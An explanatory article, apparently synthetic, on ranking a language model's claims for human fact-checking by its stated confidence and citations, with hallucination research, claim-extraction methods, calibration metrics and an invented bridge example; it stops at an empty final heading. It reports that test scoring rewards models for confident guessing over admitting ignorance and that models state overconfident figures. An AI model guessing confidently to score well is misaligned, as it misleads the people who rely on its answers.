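# Using a Language Model's Stated Uncertainty and Citations to Direct Human Fact-Checking

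## What the method is and what it assumes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products. The text is usually fluent and mostly right, but some of it is false, and the false statements are worded as confidently as the true ones. Anyone who has to answer for the text, such as an editor or a lawyer, therefore has to check it. One way to make the checking manageable is to have the model list its factual statements, rate its confidence in each and give its sources. The ratings and sources are then used to choose which statements a person checks first.

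Checking is slow, so it matters which statements a reviewer chooses to check. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often models make things up in long conversations, two postgraduate students checked the factual statements in ten model-written answers about research papers. Checking a little over 120 statements took around ten hours, or about five minutes each, because the students had to understand the papers first. At that pace, a report with forty factual statements would take more than three hours to check, and a reviewer with fifty minutes could check only ten of them.

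Reviewers using this method check individual claims. A claim is one statement in a text that can be true or false by itself and that a reviewer can check separately. For example, a sentence that gives a bridge's designer and opening year contains two claims, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

### How a false detail gets into a fluent text

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next piece a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, the developer trains it to follow instructions and make fewer errors.

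Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that perfectly accurate training text would not eliminate hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model learns well from enough text, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a pretrained model has learned that a date comes next but may have learned nothing about which date, so it can produce a well-formed sentence with the wrong one.

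Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues consider how often this classifier is wrong on a mixture of half true and half false statements. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. A classifier with no information is wrong half the time, so a model with no information about a person's birthday will be wrong nearly every time it states one. This is expected, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are false.

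The proof estimates how many facts are in that position using an idea from Alan Turing, that the share of things appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these appear many times. The bound applies to pretrained models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, and later training reduces errors.

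References to books and articles fit this account badly. Publications are mentioned in many places, so few facts about them should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for false references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The errors do seem to come from imperfect recall. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references from several models, classed only 6.0% of the false ones as outright fabrications. It labelled another 58.3% "probable real", and 31% were near misses, which it attributes to models retrieving part of a real reference and rebuilding the rest imperfectly. A reviewer who knows the field will recognise much of such a reference and can easily accept it without checking.

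Later training could in principle teach a model to write "I don't know", but developers choose between models using test scores, and most tests are scored in a way that discourages that answer. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

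Guesses made under such scoring also tend to be precise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been a better answer than any of them. A model may give an exact date only because the sentence called for one, whereas an exact date from a human writer usually means that somebody looked it up.

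Many products now let the model search the web and work from the pages it finds. This helps a good deal. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 got 55.8% right on questions it had to answer from memory and 77.7% on questions where it could search, and Claude 4.5 Opus went from 30.6% to 73.2%. The two sets of questions differ, so the gaps are only a rough guide. Fan and colleagues ran the same test with and without search, and split the errors by kind:

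| Model (research questions) | False references | Content the source did not support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

When a model can search, then, its typical error is to cite a real work that does not support the sentence. The models tested were from late 2025, and the questions were chosen to be hard. Newer models still hallucinate: *GauntletScore* (2026) cites rates of 6.5 to 19.2% for the newest models of four leading developers in October 2026, when the task was only to summarise a document they were given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research by Kalai and his co-authors, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, however good the search, because some questions have no answer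 to find, though a model can still decline to answer.

### What the reviewer asks the model for

The first request is for a list of specifics, meaning checkable details such as names, dates, numbers, quotations and references. The list shows how much there is to check and where it is. It gives little indication of which items are wrong, although the birthday argument gives a reviewer some reason to worry more about an obscure detail than a famous one.

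The next signal is stated confidence, the probability or verbal degree of certainty that the model gives for each claim. It is the only signal that is directly about error. Its usefulness depends on how often claims with low confidence are wrong, which varies by model and subject.

A good citation makes a claim faster to check because the reviewer knows which page to open. If the cited work does not exist or does not support the claim, that is itself a warning that the claim may be wrong.

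The training page *Why it makes things up* has a prompt that combines the first two. It asks the model to list every claim that depends on a specific name, date, number, quotation or citation, rate its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and say whether the claim comes from something it has seen repeatedly or from inference. The page describes the result as "a verification queue, not a clearance certificate" and advises readers to check every medium and low item and spot-check the highs.

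A flag is any indication from the model that a claim may be wrong or needs checking, such as a "low" rating or a remark in the text that a date is uncertain.

### Deciding where to look, and deciding what is true

In this method, a reviewer uses a model's stated uncertainty and citations to decide which claims to check first, not which are true. A reviewer who deletes the claims marked as uncertain and keeps the confidently stated ones without opening any source is not following the method, though this shortcut is tempting because it takes no time.

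Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on what reliable AI requires, that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty measure the state of the model. A model can be confident in a falsehood. If an error is consistent throughout the training text, the model will repeat it with high confidence every time it is asked. Low confidence is a reason to look more closely at a claim, but to establish whether the claim is right or wrong, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the model. This is also why asking the same model to confirm its own claim adds little.

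Suppose the forty-claim report contains eight wrong claims, and the model flags ten claims in all. These figures are invented, but every reviewer faces the same four outcomes, since a claim can be right or wrong and flagged or unflagged.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 5 (the check catches an error) | 5 (the check costs five minutes) | 10 |
| **Unflagged** | 3 (the error goes out) | 27 (nothing lost) | 30 |
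| **Total** | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Flag recall is the share of all wrong claims that the model flagged (five out of eight, or about 63%). Flag precision is the share of flagged claims that turn out wrong (five out of ten, or 50%). Checking ten claims at random would have caught two errors on average, so these flags are useful. Neither number means much alone. A model that flagged all forty claims would have perfect recall and a precision of 20%, but the reviewer would still have to check every claim.

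The three unflagged wrong claims are the dangerous ones. A flagged claim that turns out to be right takes only a few minutes to check, but an unflagged wrong claim goes out under the reviewer's name without her knowing, in a document that readers now believe somebody has checked. If she checks only the flagged claims, she can calculate flag precision from her own notes but not flag recall, because the errors that would lower recall are all among the claims she didn't check.

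*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this cell directly, as the fraction of wrong answers that a limited review leaves unchecked. If the reviewer checks exactly the flagged claims, that fraction is one minus flag recall, which is three out of eight here. The paper's test set has 720 answers, half of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 144. Reviewing in random order leaves 80% of the wrong answers unchecked. Even a perfect ranking leaves 60% unchecked, because the reviewer can get to only 144 of the 360 wrong answers.

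Invented references in scientific papers are a large real-world example of errors that carry no warning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matched 111 million references against bibliographic databases. From the rise in unmatched titles since language models came into wide use, they estimated that four large collections of papers took in 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most were scattered across many papers that otherwise looked sound, and made up a small share of each paper's reference list. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references in manuscripts sent to the preprint site arXiv got past its moderators, who do not routinely audit reference lists. The team also followed a set of biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of their invented references were still there after publication.

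### The procedure

1. Split the text into separate claims and mark the specifics in each.
2. Have the model state its confidence in every claim and give a source where it has one.
3. Open the cited sources, starting with those behind important claims, and see whether they exist and support the text.
4. Rank the remaining claims by how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how long a check would take.
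5. Check claims from the top of the list against independent sources, and correct or cut what fails.
6. Check a random sample of the unflagged claims as well.
7. Stop when the checking budget (the time or number of checks available) runs out or the remaining risk is acceptable, and record what nobody checked.

The sixth step is the easiest to skip when time is short, but it is the only one that gives the reviewer any evidence about the dangerous cell.

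### What has to be true for it to work

The method works only if the signals carry some information about error, and there is reason to think models contain such information. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten small open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering before the first word of its reply. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the lean was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier trained on the parts of the network behind this decision did 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own lean, so the network contained some information that its behaviour didn't reflect. The study measured an internal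 quantity, but a reviewer sees only the model's words. It also tested whether questions had answers, which is different from whether a given claim is true.

Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that did not exist, but were more likely to make something up about real but obscure ones. This may be because the training text contains a few traces of the obscure works, which give a guess some chance of being right. The finding is a concern for serious reports because they mention many real but obscure things.

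The method also assumes that the reviewer will check what the model flagged and won't treat the rest as cleared. *GauntletScore* argues that a safeguard that depends on a tired person remembering to check does not scale, and proposes automatically checking every claim against its evidence. That is a serious alternative, and it is getting cheaper to run. But the automatic checker that Fan and colleagues built disagreed with the students' agreed verdict on about one claim in eight when judging whether a source supported the content. (The two students disagreed with each other on about one in thirteen.) People still have to do some of the checking, and they can use a machine's verdicts as another signal of where to look. Some settings leave no choice about what to check. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a United States federal appeals court, proposed that a human verify every cited authority,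 quotation and citation in a filing prepared with generative AI. Under such a rule, reviewers could use flags to decide what to check first, but not to skip anything.

Finally, the method assumes that independent evidence exists and that the reviewer can reach it. Such evidence usually exists for dates, figures and quotations. But Liu and colleagues point out that much of what a model contributes is judgement, such as how to weigh speed against readability in a piece of software, and no document settles whether the judgement is sound. The method is of little help with such judgements. A source is independent only if its content does not derive from the model's output or from the same mistaken origin. Published papers now contain invented references, so finding a reference in someone else's bibliography does not prove that the work exists.

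## Turning a text into a list of claims to check

Suppose a model has written this paragraph for a guide to a river valley. The bridge, the people and the book are invented.

> The Aldmoor Bridge is one of the most graceful structures in the county. Edith Larne designed it, and it opened in 1931 at a cost of £212,000. Four years later, flooding closed it for eleven weeks, because the engineers had ignored a warning about the eastern pier. The county surveyor called the repair "a lesson dearly bought". According to Hobb's *Bridges of the Aldmoor Valley* (1978), traffic doubled within a decade of the reopening, which shows that the bridge revived the valley's economy.

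The paragraph has five sentences and, by a reasonable count, thirteen claims. A person can split it into claims in a few minutes and a model can do it in seconds, but both have to follow the same steps.

### From sentences to claims

Some sentences contain nothing to check. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, count a statement as a factual claim only if evidence could show it to be true or false. Their extraction method, Claimify, first discards sentences without factual claims and removes the opinion from sentences that mix the two. It would discard the opening sentence here because no evidence could show which structures are graceful.

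The next step is to replace words that depend on context with what they refer to. "It" becomes "the Aldmoor Bridge", and "four years later" becomes "1935". This works better before the sentences are divided, because a fragment like "flooding closed it" no longer shows what "it" was. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared several set-ups against facts people wrote out by hand, and got its best results by restoring context first, then splitting one sentence at a time.

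Claimify puts the words it adds in square brackets, which is worth copying. The bracketed words are inferred, so they deserve more suspicion than words from the text. If the bridge really opened in 1932, for example, the inferred date of the flood is wrong too. Some gaps can't be filled. "The engineers" might be Larne's or the county's, and the paragraph doesn't make clear which. Claimify drops sentences like that, but a reviewer should keep them and mark them as unclear, because readers will still see them.

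A rewritten claim can also include too much context. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "in the US", but adding more than a claim needs can make it hard to tell which part is wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims had more context than they needed.

The next step is to split compound sentences into separate claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that one recurring error in its own results was accepting unsplit, multi-part claims on partial evidence. A reviewer can make the same mistake if she finds a record of the 1931 opening and marks the whole second sentence as verified, including the designer and the cost. There is no natural place to stop splitting, though. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into two, and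 eventually into "California exists". A workable rule is to split wherever one part could be right and another wrong, and to stop when each claim can be checked with a single lookup.

Each claim should keep the dates and conditions that limit it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Without the year and the exclusion, this becomes a different claim and may be false.

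Finally, each claim needs a note of where it appears in the text, so that the reviewer can go back and correct it. Any citation also has to stay with the claim it belongs to. This is hard with the last sentence of the paragraph, because Hobb is the source for the traffic figure, but the conclusion about the economy could be Hobb's or the model's own.

This is the full list, with invented confidence ratings:

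| No. | Claim | Type of specific | Stated confidence | Source given | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edith Larne designed the Aldmoor Bridge. | Name | High | None | 2 |
| 2 | The Aldmoor Bridge opened in 1931. | Date | High | None | 2 |
| 3 | The Aldmoor Bridge cost £212,000 [to build]. | Number | Low | None | 2 |
| 4 | Flooding closed the Aldmoor Bridge in [1935]. | Date | Medium | None | 3 |
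| 5 | The [1935] closure lasted eleven weeks. | Number | Low | None | 3 |
| 6 | The engineers [unclear whose] had a warning about the eastern pier. | None | Medium | None | 3 |
| 7 | The engineers ignored the warning. | None | Medium | None | 3 |
| 8 | The bridge closed because the engineers had ignored the warning. | None (cause) | Medium | None | 3 |
| 9 | The county surveyor called the repair [after the flood] "a lesson dearly bought". | Quotation | Low | None | 4 |
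| 10 | Hobb wrote *Bridges of the Aldmoor Valley* (1978). | Reference | Medium | None | 5 |
| 11 | Hobb's book contains the traffic figure in claim 12. | Reference | Medium | Hobb | 5 |
| 12 | Traffic [on the bridge] doubled within a decade of the reopening. | Number | Medium | Hobb | 5 |
| 13 | The bridge revived the valley's economy. | None (inference) | High | Unclear | 5 |

### Asking the model for the list

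The usual way to get a list of claims to check is to ask the model that wrote the text. White and colleagues described this in 2023 as the "fact check list" pattern, in a catalogue of reusable prompts for ChatGPT. The user tells the model to end every answer with a list of the facts it depends on, especially those that would undermine the answer if they were wrong. The list goes at the end so that the reader knows what the answer says before seeing what to check. The user can also restrict the list to one subject, such as security in an answer about software.

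In the original pattern, the model lists only the fundamental facts. That is sensible for a quick answer, but the model selects which facts matter, and the reviewer never sees the ones it left out. When someone is responsible for the whole text, it is safer to have the model list every claim and let the reviewer choose which to check.

The table lists the type of detail in each claim because this suggests where a reviewer should look. A quotation has to be checked against the original document, while a date may only need a register. Each claim needs its own confidence rating because, as Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, one score for a whole answer doesn't show the reader which sentence to trust.

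The wording of the request matters because a model can correct an error while listing the claims. If it corrects a wrong date, a reviewer who works from the list will miss the error that remains in the text. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on biographies of 176 well-known people in which he had altered a year. When the instructions told the model to correct anything it knew to be wrong, 108 of the 170 claims that mentioned the year gave the original year instead of the altered one. With a neutral instruction, only 4 of 186 did. A request to list claims should therefore never ask the model to correct them. The extraction prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) tells the model to leave wrong information as it stands.

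A request along these lines covers the points so far:

> List every statement in the text below that evidence could show to be true or false, one per row. Keep the original wording, including any mistakes. Replace pronouns with names and put anything you add in square brackets. For each row, give the type of specific, your confidence, the source if the text names one, and the sentence number. Include causes, comparisons and conclusions as well as names and numbers. Do not stop at a fixed number of rows.

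### How accurate the lists are

Most automatic extraction methods build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure the accuracy of model-written biographies. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) noted that this method assumes the list of facts is complete and faithful to the biography, although splitting can add or omit information.

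Later methods tried to fix this. SAFE (2024) restores context in a separate step. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps their dates and places attached. DnD (2024) splits the text into claims and restores their context in one prompt. Metropolitansky and Larson ran these three methods and Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. They measured how many checkable details each method's list omitted and how many of its claims did not follow from the text. They also searched for evidence on each claim twice, with and without its full context, to see whether the verdict changed.

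| Method | Checkable details omitted | Claims that did not follow from the text | Claims whose verdict changed with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12.4% | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 7.8% | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 12.6% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 43.9% | 0.8% | 11.9% |

DnD missed the least but altered or added the most, while VeriScore was almost perfectly faithful and left out nearly half of the checkable details. A check of a list's accuracy alone would have rated VeriScore best. (GPT-4o also did the judging, in a test designed by Claimify's makers, though they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels when they went through a sample by hand.)

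Newer models alter fewer claims. *TriQua* tested three methods with Qwen3.5, a large open model from 2026. On biographies, about 0.5% of the claims did not follow from the text. On longer answers about subjects such as virology and business, the figure was between 1.5% and 7.1%, depending on the method. Between 2.0% and 8.7% of the claims in those answers could not be understood on their own. A second model, acting as judge, mostly gave higher figures. The biographies FActScore is known for are evidently an easy case, and an ordinary report is probably more like the longer answers.

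Lost context does more damage than these percentages suggest, because a claim that has lost its condition can pass a check that the full sentence would fail. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four people reviewed 451 claims extracted by SAFE and judged 12.7% incomplete. Half of the incomplete claims were missing a condition. One, for example, was that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more, but it left out the condition that jewellery demand disappears. In a second, deliberately difficult set, people filled in what was missing and the team checked the claims again. About a quarter of the completed claims got a different verdict, with far fewer supported and many more contradicted.

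A reviewer who can check only ten claims in a report can split the text into claims to choose which ones to check, then go back to the full sentence to check each one. Splitting may make the check itself less accurate. When *TriQua* gave a model short claims together with the relevant evidence, the model did slightly better judging each claim whole (86.2 on a combined accuracy score) than after splitting it by any of the three methods (81.1 to 85.9). *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed.

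### Claims that never reach the list

When an extractor adds a surplus claim, the reviewer loses a few minutes. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) found invented claims in 3 of 50 lists produced by a small medical extractor, and the later checking step caught them. But a claim missing from the list gets no rating or rank, so nobody checks it. If it is wrong, the error goes unflagged, and the reviewer won't find it in the random sample of unflagged claims either if that sample is drawn from the list.

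Current models still miss many claims. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,066 forward-looking claims that people had marked in 50 filings by companies about to go public. Gemma 4 31B found 82.9% of them, GPT-6 Luna 72.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 65.6%. GPT-6 Luna found 80.4% of the claims about market opportunity but only 45.2% of those about organisation and culture, which are often vaguer. A two-page text from a model should be easier, since the filings are very long and written by people. The human lists behind such figures are also imperfect. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that its own field has no dataset in which someone has marked every claim.

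Some omissions come from the prompt's instructions. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) limits the list to ten claims, or four per sentence if that is fewer, so it would omit at least three of the thirteen claims in the Aldmoor paragraph. The prompt in *Why it makes things up* covers only specifics, so it would probably miss claims 6, 7, 8 and 13. An editor would want to check three of those before the price of the bridge, because they accuse some engineers of negligence.

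One remedy is to make a second list without the model. Numbers, capitalised names, quotation marks and references are easy to find with a search or a short script, and the reviewer can check each one against the model's list. The search has to include number words, because a search for digits in the Aldmoor paragraph finds 1931, £212,000 and 1978 but misses "four years later", "eleven weeks", "doubled" and "a decade".

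*VeriFact* uses a more thorough version of the same idea. A simple word-matching program compares the list with the text and marks every passage that the list doesn't account for, and people then decide whether it contains a missing claim. SAFE had extracted an average of 24.5 claims per answer, and this method found another 1.24, all about how events were connected in time or by cause. A reviewer working on paper can do the same by crossing out the words that each listed claim covers and reading what is left. Using several models also helps. Each of the three tested in *VeriFact* agreed rather poorly with the human reviewers, but together they found 85% of the missing claims that people had identified.

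A reviewer still needs to read the original text after searching it for specifics or getting a list of claims from the model, but people miss claims too. In *FactReview* (2026), participants listed the claims in research papers before seeing the system's list, and the two lists were then merged and cleaned up. On average, a participant had found 68.3% of the claims on the merged list, and the system had found 88.1%. This comparison favours the system because the merged list included its own finds, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on a hand-made list alone. For an important passage, the reviewer should mark the claims herself before getting the model's list, then check every claim that appears on either.

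### Errors that no list of specifics shows

A text can reach a wrong conclusion even when every name, number and quotation in it is right. Traffic on the Aldmoor Bridge may well have doubled, but if it doubled on every road in the country in those years, the increase shows nothing about the valley's economy. A list of only names, numbers and quotations would include the doubling but omit the conclusion about the economy. A full list would include that conclusion, as claim 13, but would still separate it from the reasoning meant to support it.

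Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test around this weakness. They took summaries of 1,303 stories and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order, so that the new version implied something false. In one example, a man's violence comes before a break-up and the woman's evening out with somebody else. When the retelling puts the evening out first, she seems to have provoked him. FActScore favored the true version over the false one 50.45% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text at once, did so 64.2% of the time. Today's models would presumably do better, but a stronger model would not fix FActScore's problem, because each fact it checks is true.

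Overstated scope is another error of this kind. A text may turn a finding from one hospital into a statement about patients in general, or a tendency into a rule, while correctly reporting the study, its date and its figures. Words like "all", "only", "first" and "proves" can signal this error, but an extractor can easily drop them when it rephrases a claim. Losing the scope can also make a true sentence look false. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a man who defends government regulation on a podcast about electric cars. If the list records only that he "supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulating something else and reject the claim.

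Missing context is the hardest to catch because there is nothing on the page to mark. *SoK* distinguishes whether a statement is sound from whether it misleads, and warns that splitting a text into claims can preserve soundness but lose what the text implied. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim until one learns of a missing condition or an omitted fact that counts against the claim, and leaves open how to detect such cases.

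Once the list is complete, the reviewer should reread the text as an argument. Wherever it uses "because", "therefore" or "which shows", she can write the inference as a separate claim and ask whether it would follow if all the surrounding facts were true. This will catch the inference about the bridge and the economy, but somebody has to open the book to learn that on the next page Hobb attributes the extra traffic to a quarry.

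## How well stated confidence picks out wrong claims

The list for the Aldmoor paragraph has a confidence rating beside every claim. These ratings are useful only if claims with low ratings are wrong more often than claims with high ones. Researchers have tested this on trivia, medical exams, biographies and unsolved mathematics, and the ratings' ability to rank correct claims above wrong ones ranged from nearly perfect to hardly better than chance.

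### Four ways to get a signal

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in a claim is to ask for a number, such as the probability from 0 to 100 that the claim is right. Early models needed special training for this. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to add a probability to each answer. Their target was the model's actual accuracy on groups of similar questions, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could give such probabilities on request.

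A model can also express doubt in words. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a scale from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. Hedges such as "probably" are easy for a reviewer to notice but are a fairly weak signal. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averaged results over five models and found that, on every dataset, hedges separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities or disagreement between samples did.

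Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model gave to each small piece of text as it wrote. A program can average them over a claim with almost no extra computation, but many developers don't make them available. They also reflect uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may strongly favour 1931 over other years but give "opened in 1931" and "dates from 1931" similar probabilities. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the model whether a claim is true and use the probability of "yes", a measure called P(True). *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that token probabilities may be less reliable in recent reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

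The last way is to ask the same question several times, each in a new conversation, and see how far the answers agree. If five attempts at the bridge's opening year give 1931, 1931, 1934, 1929 and 1931, agreement on 1931 is 60%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first, so that "1931" and "the year 1931" count as the same answer. Sampling works with any model, but each sample requires generating another full answer.

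### Calibration and discrimination

Four measures appear in most studies of these signals. In the table, p is the stated confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The average of (p − y)² | 0 |
| Calibration gap | The average of (p − y); above 0 means overconfidence | 0 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Sort claims into bands by confidence. In each band, take the difference between average confidence and the share of right claims, ignoring its sign. Average over the bands, weighted by their size. | 0 |
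| AUROC | Take every pair of one right and one wrong claim. Score 1 if the right claim has higher confidence, ½ for a tie, 0 otherwise. Average the scores. | 1 (chance is 0.5) |

Suppose four models state their confidence in the same ten claims, of which eight are right and two are wrong. The first three follow simple rules. The fourth, which is more realistic, gives the right claims 95, 95, 90, 90, 90, 80, 70 and 60%, and the wrong ones 90 and 50%.

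| Ratings | Brier score | Calibration gap | ECE (ten bands) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% for right claims, 95% for wrong ones | 0.181 | +0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 95% for everything | 0.183 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 80% for everything | 0.160 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Realistic mixture | 0.139 | +0.01 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The realistic model's AUROC comes from sixteen pairs, since each of the two wrong claims is paired with all eight right ones. The wrong claim at 50% is below all eight, which scores 8. The wrong claim at 90% is below two right claims and tied with three, which scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The total is 11.5 out of 16, or 0.72.

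Suppose a model makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and gives 99% to the right ones and 95% to the wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, because every claim it rates at 95% is false, but a reviewer who starts with the lowest ratings will find both errors in her first two checks. If the model gave 95% to all ten claims, she would have nothing to sort by. The same would be true if it gave them all 80%, even though it would then be perfectly calibrated and have a better Brier score than it did with the 99% and 95% ratings.

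AUROC, which measures discrimination, is the more useful measure for a reviewer deciding what to check first. Calibration matters more for estimating how many errors remain, and it is easier to fix. Abbasli and colleagues applied two standard corrections that fit a formula to answers of known accuracy and use it to rescale the confidence scores of other answers. On trivia questions, one of them cut the ECE of the open model Llama 3.1 from 0.046 to 0.013. The ranking did not improve, because this rescaling keeps the answers in the same order.

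ECE is also unreliable on small samples. The realistic model has the worst ECE of the four mainly because four of its ratings are each alone in a band. The same ratings give an ECE of 0.19 with ten bands and 0.15 with five.

### Scores on short questions

Most comparisons of current models report calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that were written for the benchmark and kept private. Each model answered every question three times. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were exact calculations, and a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books. The rest asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day.

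Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one.

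ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Their human volunteer makes the point better. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for Gemini, but had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer's more accurate confidence ratings almost made up for the extra mistakes.

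*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each, which it always put at 50% or higher. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and the model then attempted the other 87. Its estimates implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

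| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated chances were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than stating 50% for every conjecture (0.25). But they ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 23.5% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician with time for only a few conjectures would have done well to follow the ranking and ignore the percentages. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, some of them linked. The model had also picked these conjectures because it rated its chances highly, which probably made the overconfidence look worse. It was also forecasting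 whether it could find a proof, which is a different task from judging a statement it has already written.

The same stated confidence can also correspond to different error rates in different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that give a probability for each option. Among answers given a probability of at least 90%, 2.7% were wrong for GPT-6 Luna Decisions (979 answers) and 10.8% were wrong for Solar Decide (1,017 answers). A reviewer who left all such answers unchecked would miss four times as many errors per hundred answers with Solar Decide as with GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

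Stated confidence picks out wrong claims best on short factual questions. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a hundred trivia questions and had each model state its confidence as a number with each answer (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). After they corrected the answer key and dropped one disputed question, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are based on nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other.

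### Scores on long texts

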